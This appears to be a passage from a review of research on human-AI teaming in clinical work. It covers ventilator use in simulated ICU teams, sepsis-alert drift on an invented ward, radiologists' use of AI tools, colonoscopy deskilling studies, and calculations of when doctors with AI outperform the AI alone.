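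In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at what people do after they consult a machine. They randomly assigned 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital to 45 teams of four and filmed them. None of the teams had worked together before. Each team treated a mannequin with a pulse and a moving chest in one of three emergencies: a heart attack, a collapsed lung after multiple injuries, or septic shock.

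The AI agent was a ventilator that adjusted the patient's breathing by itself, using continuous measurements of oxygen, carbon dioxide and the lungs. It supported decisions only through the data on its screens, since it didn't suggest a diagnosis. Everyone had used it for at least six months.

An observer who didn't know the hypotheses coded 9,850 events in the videos. Consulting the ventilator meant searching its screens for information, often while changing its settings. Speaking up meant openly doubting or contradicting what a colleague said or did. Two senior doctors scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist, and the researchers split the teams at the median score.

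The better teams consulted the ventilator about 16 times per 20 minutes, compared with 19 for the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The better teams didn't speak up significantly more often either. The teams differed in what came directly after a consultation. The table shows how far each sequence departed from its expected frequency, as a $z$-value. Positive values mean the sequence was more common than expected, and values beyond ±1.96 are statistically significant.

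| Sequence | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|
| Consult ventilator, then suggest a new hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consult ventilator, then speak up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Ask a colleague, then suggest a new hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Ask a colleague, then speak up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to voice a doubt when the information comes from a machine, because they are less afraid of embarrassment or blame. A nurse might find it easier to tell a senior doctor "the score has doubled since noon" than "I think you're wrong". The researchers also warn that staff could come to hide behind the technology and keep quiet about equally valid doubts that they can't back with a machine's output.

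The evidence for a difference between better and worse teams is stronger for speaking up than for new hypotheses. If the two groups were really alike, the difference between their $z$-values would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}$. This gives a rough check:

$$\frac{5.09-0.87}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 3.0, \qquad \frac{3.01-1.55}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.0$$

Only the first is large enough to be convincing. Even that may be too high, because the analysis treats thousands of events from only 45 teams as separate.

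The negative values don't show that asking colleagues is harmful. The analysis counted only the very next event, and people often ask several questions in a row, so other events come directly after a question less often. The coding rules also created part of the pattern, because they defined speaking up as something that followed a consultation with the ventilator or a colleague.

The study also can't show that consulting the ventilator made teams perform better. A doctor who already suspects a collapsed lung might check the ventilator for confirmation and then contradict a colleague. In that case, the doctor's skill would explain both that sequence and the good result. The type of emergency could matter too, since ventilator readings probably help more with a collapsed lung than with a heart attack. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causes and that people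 may behave differently in a simulation.

The Duke nurses also had information from a machine, yet some of them still deferred to the doctor. One possible reason is that the Duke nurses described the screen by phone to a doctor who couldn't see it, whereas the simulated teams stood around the same patient and could all look at the ventilator.

### When a team needs an explanation

If the doctor can't see the screen, the software could at least give the nurse reasons to pass on, though more explanation isn't always welcome. Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, asked 44 people to set up small computer networks in a simulator. Each person connected the cables while an AI teammate configured the devices. A hidden researcher played the AI, following a script. In one exercise, the AI announced only when it was starting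 and finishing a task. In the other, it also showed the commands it was using and explained why.

People rated the AI that explained less as more trustworthy (1.96 against 1.77 on a five-point scale) and more competent (1.84 against 1.67). The extra explanation didn't measurably improve their understanding of what the AI was doing or why. Whether the AI asked permission before each action or acted without asking made no clear difference.

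These differences are statistically significant but small. The scores are also surprisingly low for a teammate that followed a tested script. A score of 1 meant "strongly disagree", so people on average disagreed that either version was trustworthy or competent. If the scale had been reversed by mistake, the finding would reverse too. Each participant worked with one AI and no other people, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an explanation suits one colleague and distracts another.

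Hauptman and colleagues think the constant messages interrupted people's work and made the AI seem less independent, as if people were expected to give it input. The task was also simple, and most participants had some experience with computer systems. Only 14% asked the AI for further explanation.

Twelve of the participants then joined design workshops about an imagined IT support team. From these discussions, Hauptman and colleagues identified four things that determine a team's "need to know":

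- how confident the AI is in its decision
- how complex the task is, especially for the person receiving the explanation
- how much harm a mistake could do
- whether people can go back and check the explanation later

Participants wanted to receive explanations through the team's existing channels, such as its system for logging support requests. They also wanted the AI's terms to match their own. One pointed out that "survey" means an examination of computers to a security specialist but a questionnaire to a psychologist. In a hospital, "sepsis" also means different things to different people.

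On the ward, the software would show a short message for a routine alert and add reasons when the score is based on incomplete data or when a patient is about to start antibiotics. A new nurse might see more explanation than an experienced one. The software would save the full explanation in the patient's record, where the doctor on the next shift could find it.

Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* and similarly concluded that people respond best to transparency that is "selective and timed". The review is weaker support than it seems, because its main evidence for explaining only when a need arises is the study by Hauptman and colleagues, and it didn't formally rate the quality of the studies it included. It does cite some separate evidence. In an experiment by Paleja and colleagues, explanations helped novices but slowed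 experts down. In another, by Momose and colleagues, teams performed better and reported more trust when people and AI shared one view of the work than when the information was split up.

A shared view shows people what the system is doing, which the National Academies committee calls "display transparency," but doesn't explain why. The committee thinks people under time pressure have to rely on the display. It treats explanations as mainly backward-looking, and mostly useful for improving people's mental models for next time. If the patient's blood pressure is falling, the team needs to see the current score, any missing data and who is on the way. A full account of how the model weighed her pulse can wait for the case review. The committee also reports a more pessimistic view that people in demanding military settings will be too busy even for the display and will have to learn about the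 system in briefings before and after the event.

### Does the software need to know what its teammates know?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to assume that only people need situation awareness. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) criticizes existing models for treating awareness as purely human and machines as just another part of the situation for people to monitor. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) argues that team members have to work out which information the others need, and that artificial members should be able to do this too. To do so, artificial members need some representation of what the others intend.

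According to the National Academies committee, this would involve the software keeping up-to-date models of the task, its human teammates' state, and its own performance and limits. "Awareness" here means stored and updated information and doesn't imply consciousness. Sepsis software with such models might detect that the doctor is busy with a resuscitation and send the alert to someone else. It might also leave out an explanation that the nurse has already read twice.

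The alternative is to make the system easy for people to coordinate around. *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019), a survey, summarises work by Johnson that identifies three requirements for effective teaming. Observability means each side can see what the other is doing and plans to do. Predictability means they can anticipate each other's actions, and directability means a person can steer the system. On the ward, a board could show that the doctor opened the alert at 02:14 and that nobody has taken charge. The staff would decide what to do next, and any of them could reassign the alert.

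Some evidence suggests that visibility helps even when the software has no model of its users. The committee describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which people worked with a software agent that sometimes gave bad advice. When the agent also displayed its reasoning, people correctly followed its advice 11% more often and correctly rejected it 12% more often. Adding the agent's uncertainty raised correct rejections by another 14%, but correct use of its advice by only 2%. However, the experiment tested whether people used the agent well, not whether several people coordinated around it.

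The evidence for software that models people is also indirect. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe a drone search-and-rescue study that used physiological signals to infer when an operator was best placed to do a particular subtask, and a service robot that inferred what its user needed and spoke only when relevant. Neither example shows that such a system works better than a good shared display. According to the committee, it is an open question whether an AI system's awareness of its operator improves its performance at all. *AI Enabling Technologies* also lists as an open question how much observability, predictability and directability each task requires.

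The two positions are closer than they look, because Johnson's observability means that people and software can each observe the other. Even a record of who has opened an alert is a very simple model of the team. The positions differ mainly on how far the software should go beyond such records and act on guesses about what people understand or intend.

Those guesses could be dangerous with a sepsis alert. The software can record that the doctor opened the message, which is evidence of perception, but the record doesn't show whether the doctor understood the 12% or plans to come. If the software inferred that the doctor was dealing with the patient and stopped alerting the others, it would repeat the mistake the three staff members made at the start. A display that says "opened, nobody assigned" shows people what is still uncertain, so they can ask.

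The case for modelling teammates is stronger when software performs tasks itself. The committee's argument starts from future teams in which people and AI hand work back and forth as conditions change. Software that might do this needs data on whether a person is already doing a task before it takes over, and on whether anyone is free before it hands one back. A decision-support system that only posts a score has no tasks to exchange, so a clear display and a named person to respond seem the better place to start.

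## What does a system demand once it becomes part of professional practice?

A clear display and a named responder help the ward deal with tonight's alert. Someone also has to compare many patients over months to find out whether the alerts have become less accurate since the spring, and whether the nurses could still recognise sepsis if the software failed.

Suppose the invented ward keeps the necessary records for a year. At first, the software performs as it did before. For every 1,000 patients, it raises 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct, and it misses 10 of the 50 patients with sepsis.

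### Where the system tends to fail

Staff mostly learn about a system from the cases they happen to see, which can mislead them. If 30% of alerts are right, a nurse who has handled five has a 17% chance ($0.7^5$) of having seen only false alarms. On a ward with 30 such nurses, about five would have some reason to think the alerts useless. Missed cases are even harder to learn from, because they are rare and the nurse may have gone home before anyone makes the diagnosis.

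After three months, a pharmacist reviews the records of the 10 missed patients. Six were taking beta-blockers, compared with about a fifth of the ward's sepsis patients. Chance would rarely produce such a gap. One doctor had already noticed the problem in a single patient, but now the whole ward knows to be wary of low scores in anyone taking beta-blockers.

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, found that clinicians rely heavily on their own experience with a system. The researchers interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses at a 285-bed US hospital in 2018 and 2019. All 20 had used TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it only checked whether readings had passed fixed limits. The clinicians still used it because they had watched how it behaved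 with different kinds of patients, and colleagues and published tests supported it. The screen starred the readings that had contributed most to an alert, but clinicians had little time to explore such features.

The clinicians trusted TREWS, but they may not have known where it tended to fail, because the interviewers didn't test whether anyone could predict its mistakes. The interviewers also recruited only people who had used it for six months, which probably left out anyone who had stopped using it.

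Other professionals never come to trust a system, even after years. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Over ten months from January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours watching over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. One AI tool marked possible nodules on lung scans, another marked possible cancers on mammograms, and a third estimated a child's bone age from a hand x-ray. None of the tools explained its results, and each disagreed with the radiologists in most of the cases observed.

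Only the lung radiologists regularly used the results. When the tool marked something they hadn't, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks this way, then rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation". In the other two departments, radiologists ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

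The departments had different opportunities to check the tools' results. A lung scan consists of many images that a radiologist can explore, whereas the bone-age tool and the radiologist both worked from a single x-ray. Breast radiologists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, so one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half to their day. The lung tool probably also suited its users' needs better. Lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and the tool showed them where to look. Breast radiologists struggled most with deciding whether a spot was malignant, and an unexplained mark didn't help them do that.

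Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't tell which department was right, because they lacked long-term results for the patients. The breast radiologists may have been sensible to dismiss a tool that marked so much harmless tissue.

Radiology has not settled the matter since. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar as saying that the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol want to divide the work more clearly, and Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* describes their three options. The AI could prepare the case before the radiologist interprets it, the radiologist could interpret it first and leave tasks such as drafting the report to the AI, or the AI could handle routine cases alone. The last option would spare radiologists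 many disagreements with the software, but seeing fewer ordinary scans might make it harder for them to notice when its results had changed.

### When the patients or the system change

In the fifth month, the ward takes in patients from a geriatric unit that has closed. The software still catches 80% of sepsis cases in both groups, but it wrongly flags 30% of the older patients without sepsis, compared with 10% of the others.

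| Per 1,000 patients | Patients | With sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patient group | 600 | 30 | 24 | 57 | 30% |
| Patients from the geriatric unit | 400 | 30 | 24 | 111 | 18% |
| Whole ward | 1,000 | 60 | 48 | 168 | 22% |

The software works as well as before for the original group, but the nurses now get 216 alerts per 1,000 patients instead of 135 and may conclude that it has gotten worse. If the hospital tracked only the ward's overall figure, it might raise the threshold for everyone and miss more sepsis in the original group.

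In the eighth month, the developer releases an update to suit hospitals where sepsis is rarer. The update lowers the model's constant, $b_0$, by 0.5. For the woman who had bowel surgery, $z$ would then have been −2.5 instead of −2.0:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.5}} \approx 7.6\%$$

With the update, the same readings would have given the patient a score of 7.6% instead of 12%, too low to trigger an alert at the 10% threshold. Staff would have to relearn what the absence of an alert means. Before installing the update, the hospital could run both versions on last year's patients and show staff which patients would gain or lose an alert.

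Clinicians can also prompt changes to a system. The TREWS developers learned from clinicians and the hospital's quality team that doctors might reject a warning they couldn't confirm at the bedside, so they set TREWS to alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Hospital staff could also adapt the interface and the sensitivity of the alerts to their own patients. Henry and colleagues think delaying alerts probably helped clinicians accept the system, but it meant some warnings came later. It also made the absence of an alert harder to interpret, since the patient might have a low risk, or a high risk but no organ dysfunction yet.

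This is the clearest case of mutual adjustment in these field studies. Clinicians changed how they found and prioritised patients, and the developers changed the software in response to clinicians. In the radiology study, only people adjusted, because US rules stopped the approved tools from learning in use and the vendors released no new versions during the fieldwork. The breast and bone-age departments did little more than adopt the tools. Radiologists there opened the results but seldom let them affect a diagnosis. At Duke, Sandhu and colleagues recorded that the hospital changed its routine by dropping some of the required phone calls about sepsis.

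Later figures on TREWS mainly show that clinicians kept using it. Over two years at five hospitals, the system screened 469,419 patient encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. But two-year totals can't show whether clinicians became better at judging the alerts or whether the meaning of an alert changed.

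Recent reviews found little evidence on such changes. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies. Of the 18 with enough detail about implementation, they counted only three in which the system had reached deployment or maintenance. That count looks too low, because they also describe a heart-attack alarm, a falls alert, an imaging-order tool and other systems in live use. Their findings about upkeep are more reliable. Most studies treated the model as fixed and had no explicit plan to update it when patients or practice changed. One exception adjusted its probabilities using doctors' input, but its developers had tried it on only 29 real patient cases. Only 16% of studies tested the model outside the place where it was developed.

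*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) found 11 studies of systems in use, lasting from about one month to a year. The systems helped most consistently with well-defined tasks such as screening, referral and reducing alerts, and rarely improved patients' health. All the studies had a high, serious or critical risk of bias. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so they couldn't show whether clinicians' reliance on it changed over time. The studies offer evidence of adoption and some effects, but very little about how clinicians and AI work together.

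One system in the primary care review did adjust continually to its users. Chen and colleagues built software that predicted whether a clinician would respond to a reminder about shingles vaccination and hid the reminder if a response was unlikely. They retrained it every day. Over about two months, clinicians ordered as many vaccinations as before. This is encouraging for a low-risk reminder, but the same approach could be dangerous for sepsis alerts. If busy nurses ignored alerts about elderly patients, the retrained software would hide similar alerts, and the nurses would have fewer chances to discover that some had been correct.

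### What counts as a finding

A system can also change what professionals record as a problem. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of AI in bowel examinations, reports that doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps. Removing these polyps does little to prevent cancer, but it adds laboratory costs and may worry patients. A department that judged the software only by the number of polyps removed would count the extra removals as a success.

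Rules about when to follow the AI can increase the number of findings. One breast radiologist explained that she couldn't cancel a biopsy of an area that concerned her just because the tool hadn't marked it. Her caution is understandable, since the tool might have missed a cancer. But if every department worked that way, the AI could add suspicious areas to a radiologist's list and never remove any. Over months, more patients would have follow-up tests, even if cancer were no more common.

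With sepsis alerts, staff can change the very outcome the hospital uses to judge the software, because the research definition counts only patients with organ dysfunction for whom staff have ordered a culture and antibiotics. Go back to the ward's first 135 alerts, 40 of them right. Suppose the alerts prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 of the other 95 patients, whose organ dysfunction has a different cause. Those patients now count as sepsis cases, and the share of alerts that are right rises:

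$$\frac{40+10}{135} \approx 37\%$$

The software is no more accurate than before. Now suppose instead that early treatment prevents organ dysfunction in 10 of the 40 patients who were developing sepsis. They never meet the definition, so their alerts look false, and the share falls:

$$\frac{40-10}{135} \approx 22\%$$

This time the software looks worse because it helped. If both happen at once, the hospital's report still shows 30%, although a quarter of the patients counted as true cases are different people. A model retrained on these records would partly learn how staff had responded to the old alerts.

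The ward could deal with this by asking two doctors to review a sample of records each month without seeing the scores. They would decide whether each patient had probably had an infection that was starting to damage the organs, regardless of the treatment that followed. They would sometimes disagree, especially about patients whom early antibiotics had cured, but their judgements wouldn't depend on how many antibiotics the ward ordered.

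### Which skills staff lose or gain

Several clinicians who used TREWS worried that people would stop assessing patients for themselves. One said, "I hope that's not true, but I've seen it happen." This loss of skill, often called deskilling, might go unnoticed while the software was running, because its alerts would make up for it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks polyps during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They then switched the software on or off depending on the date. The study covered 19 endoscopists who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It compared the examinations they did without the software in the three months before its introduction with those they did without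 it in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software was introduced.

The endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They also cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on.

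*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. There is good reason not to treat the study as proof. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

The centres' workload and patients changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The endoscopists may have been more rushed, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study has no record of how long each examination took, so haste remains a possible explanation.

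The results with AI fit that suspicion. In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, which was also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. Both rates would fall if the new patients had fewer adenomas, but they would also fall if the doctors had lost some skill and the software made up for only part of the loss.

The centres with the highest initial detection rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if luck had partly raised those initial rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so there is no sign that doctors missed more of them.

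The fall was also puzzlingly fast for doctors who had practised the skill for an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to drift over so short a period, and use this to discount other trends over time as an explanation. But the same argument makes it less likely that the doctors lost the skill. They may have been paying less attention on days without AI, which a department could probably reverse more easily than a loss of skill.

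*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens when the software is taken away. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
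|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Their rate after its removal still looks higher than at the start, but most of that difference disappears when the analysis adjusts for who did the examinations. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed, but the result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't show that experienced doctors are safe from deskilling.

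The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may disappear once the software has gone. The Polish result is therefore more relevant to a hospital that wants to know how staff will cope with a one-night computer failure, because they will have been relying on the software the day before. Neither study reports that the software changed in response to the doctors, so neither observed mutual adjustment.

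Some evidence suggests that doctors learn from working with AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection didn't decline, and those who already found many adenomas improved faster. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors' skills may change over three years for other reasons. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who learned with AI later did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six endoscopists.

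Skills can also move from one part of a job to another, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call "skill reallocation" in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. An endoscopist who can count on the software to mark polyps might spend less effort scanning every frame and more on bringing the whole bowel wall into view. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish data can't show whether this shift took place.

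On the ward, the experienced nurses could lose a habit, and the newest nurses might never form it. The second problem would be harder to detect because the hospital would have no earlier results from the new nurses to compare with.

### Designs that add deliberate effort

One response is to make people do some of the work that the software could do for them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest "cognitive forcing", which means designing tasks so that users have to stop and think. In the experiments with investors and the simulated Mars landing, such effort took extra time without clearly improving decisions, and neither tested what people could do without AI months later.

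The three radiology departments followed one such rule over a longer period. Radiologists in all three formed their own judgement before opening the AI's result, but only the lung radiologists went on to examine the disagreements. Thinking first may have protected the radiologists' independence, but it didn't make them learn from the tool. The lung radiologists did the useful work afterwards, when they checked unexpected marks against the scan.

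*Critical Engagement* (2025), a paper on the ethics of medical AI, argues that this kind of engagement can improve practitioners' own work if they can understand how the model reached its recommendation. The lung radiologists' tool gave them no reasons, so they had to find their own in the images. Lebovitz and colleagues didn't test whether this made the radiologists better at reading scans without AI.

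An interruption alone may change very little. In an emergency department study that Saleem and colleagues describe, software warned doctors when the scan they had ordered seemed inappropriate. Each warning took a doctor about 24 seconds to handle, and doctors changed only 0.1% of all imaging orders in response to the warnings. That percentage includes orders that never triggered a warning, so it understates how often a warning worked, but the effect on the department was still tiny.

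van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that switching it off is enough. After the software arrived, the endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, and their unaided detection rate fell anyway. If the fall reflected a real change in the doctors, they needed something more than days without AI. They may have needed feedback, since an endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma usually has no way of knowing.

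Separate checks also need a lot of data. The 648 unaided examinations in the second period average about 34 per endoscopist. If a doctor's true detection rate is 28%, their result over 34 examinations could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low by chance. A department could detect a six-point fall across hundreds of examinations, but it couldn't tell whether a particular doctor's skills had declined.

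The ward has the same problem at the end of its year. If it hid the score for one patient in ten, it could test the nurses' unaided judgement on only about six sepsis cases per 1,000 patients, and an alert might come too late for one of them. It could instead ask each of its 30 nurses to assess 20 old records, half from patients with sepsis, first without the score and then with it. That would give 300 unaided judgements of real sepsis cases, and each nurse could find out straight away what she had missed. But an old record can't show her that a patient looks grey and has stopped making sense, so the nurses would also need some bedside practice with an experienced colleague watching.

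## Does closer teaming lead to better decisions?

A hospital can test whether the software helps nurses by having them assess old records without its score and then with it. To find out whether nurses with the software also do better than the software alone, the hospital would have to measure the software's own performance on the same records. Researchers have made this comparison many times, mostly with people who receive a single answer. The result depends on what people do when their judgment differs from the software's answer.

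### How disagreements decide the result

Suppose a person and an AI system each judge the same 1,000 cases with two possible answers, such as sepsis or no sepsis. The person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%. Their errors are independent, so the AI is wrong 10% of the time whether or not the person is right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 720 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 180 | 20 |

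The person then sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. When the two agree, the person has little reason to change their mind, so 720 decisions are right and 20 are wrong whatever the person thinks of the AI. Whether the pair does better than the AI alone depends on the other 260 cases, where they disagree.

Suppose the person follows the AI in 90% of the 180 cases where only it is right, and in 60% of the 80 cases where only the person is right. They gain 162 correct answers from the AI and keep 32 of their own:

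$$720 + 162 + 32 = 914$$

This is complementarity, since the AI alone gets 900 and the person alone gets 800. Now suppose the person is a little more stubborn and follows the AI in only 80% of the cases where only it is right:

$$720 + 144 + 32 = 896$$

The AI still helps this person to 96 more correct decisions, but the pair does slightly worse than the AI alone.

Campagner and colleagues turn this reasoning into formal conditions. Human correction means that when the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than wrong. Algorithmic correction means that when the person switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong. For people who never change an answer that the AI agrees with, complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, human correction alone decides the matter, because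 the pair's lead over the AI is the number of AI errors the person corrects minus the number of correct AI answers the person overrules:

$$32 - 18 = 14, \qquad 32 - 36 = -4$$

If people sometimes change an answer that they and the AI agree on, the conditions need a further correction for the right answers this makes wrong and the wrong answers it makes right. Every version of the conditions is a tally of past results, so none can predict whether a new system will achieve complementarity. To check the conditions, a hospital would need to record the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the final decision and the correct answer.

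The conditions also distinguish complementarity from appropriate reliance. The person who scored 914 often failed to reject bad advice, deferring to the AI in 60% of the cases where it was wrong and they were right. They still beat the AI because they rarely overruled it when it was right.

Complementarity doesn't require the person to see the AI's answer. Suppose the person marks the judgements they are certain about, and a fixed rule uses the AI's answer for everything else. If the person is certain in 40 of the 80 cases where only they are right, and in 20 of the 180 where only the AI is right, the rule gets $900 + 40 - 20 = 920$ cases right, six more than the better of the two users. These figures are invented, but *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) describes complementarity as well documented when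 researchers combine independent judgements statistically. Results are much less consistent when people interact with the AI's output. Closer teaming therefore has to beat a simple rule as well as the person and the AI alone, but few experiments include such a rule.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to data from seven clinical studies. In each study, doctors diagnosed cases without AI, then saw an AI's answer and made a final decision. The table lists the studies from the largest lead for the doctors to the largest lead for the AI. Its last two columns are calculated from the counts Campagner and colleagues published.

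| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Switched when only the AI was right | Kept their answer when only they were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel growths on video | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Spinal fractures on x-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Inflamed areas in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
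| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Signs of possible bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |

In the first three studies, doctors alone did slightly better than the AI alone, and doctors using the AI did better than either. In the other four, doctors improved when they used the AI but still did worse than the AI alone.

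Judging by Campagner and colleagues' own counts, doctors in the four studies without complementarity fell short because they relied on the AI too little and kept most of their wrong answers. If the radiologists in the knee study had switched in a third of the cases where only the AI was right, instead of a sixth, and changed nothing else, they would have beaten the AI. Campagner and colleagues instead call the shortfall a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it. But the doctors had hardly stopped correcting the AI, since they kept their answer in 85% to 91% of the cases where only they were right.

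Some individual rows warrant caution. Researchers simulated the AI's answers in five studies, and only the studies of bowel growths and spinal fractures used real systems. The spinal study shows the largest gain, but its published table contains 288 decisions, when seven doctors and 12 images should produce 84. The totals for the knee and heart studies don't match their descriptions either. The result for bowel growths comes from the endoscopy experiment by Reverberi's team, and the AI's 73% is the lowest of several possible scores, depending on how its unclear answers are counted.

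All seven studies examine transactions. They show that the same level of teaming can succeed or fail depending on whether the person or the AI performs better and how people handle disagreements.

### What larger reviews found

The same pattern appears in a much larger sample. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores between people. By convention, 0.2 is a small gap and 0.5 a medium one.

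| Comparison | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
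| The same, for open-ended work such as writing | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI clearly helped people on average, but the estimate of 0.64 may be too high because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies with this result. They found no such signs for the comparison between human-AI teams and the better of the human or AI alone. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected complementarity.

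Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for different tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was lower than the AI's own 73%.

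A rough calculation supports the suggestion. Assuming that errors were independent and that people always chose either their own answer or the AI's, those classifying birds resolved about 86% of their disagreements with the AI correctly. Those reading hotel reviews resolved only about 60% correctly, and would have resolved 69% correctly by following the AI every time. They also had fewer chances to improve on the AI.

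Healthcare reviews have reached similar conclusions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance but achieved full complementarity less often than expected.

Their other main finding, that simultaneous review beat a sequential hand-off, doesn't necessarily show that closer teaming helps, because simultaneous review can still be a transaction. A radiologist can't ask about the AI's marks on a scan, whether they are there from the start or appear later. The benefit may come from seeing both opinions while the case is fresh, or from differences between the studies that used each method. The GPT-4 trial by Everett's team, which randomised the order of the doctor's and the AI's opinions, found little difference in total score.

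Reviews of dialogue with AI are also inconclusive. Wang and colleagues pooled studies of clinicians working with language models and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently outperform the model alone in studies that tested both. Clinicians wrote better documentation with a model, but about 26% to 36% of the outputs contained factual errors.

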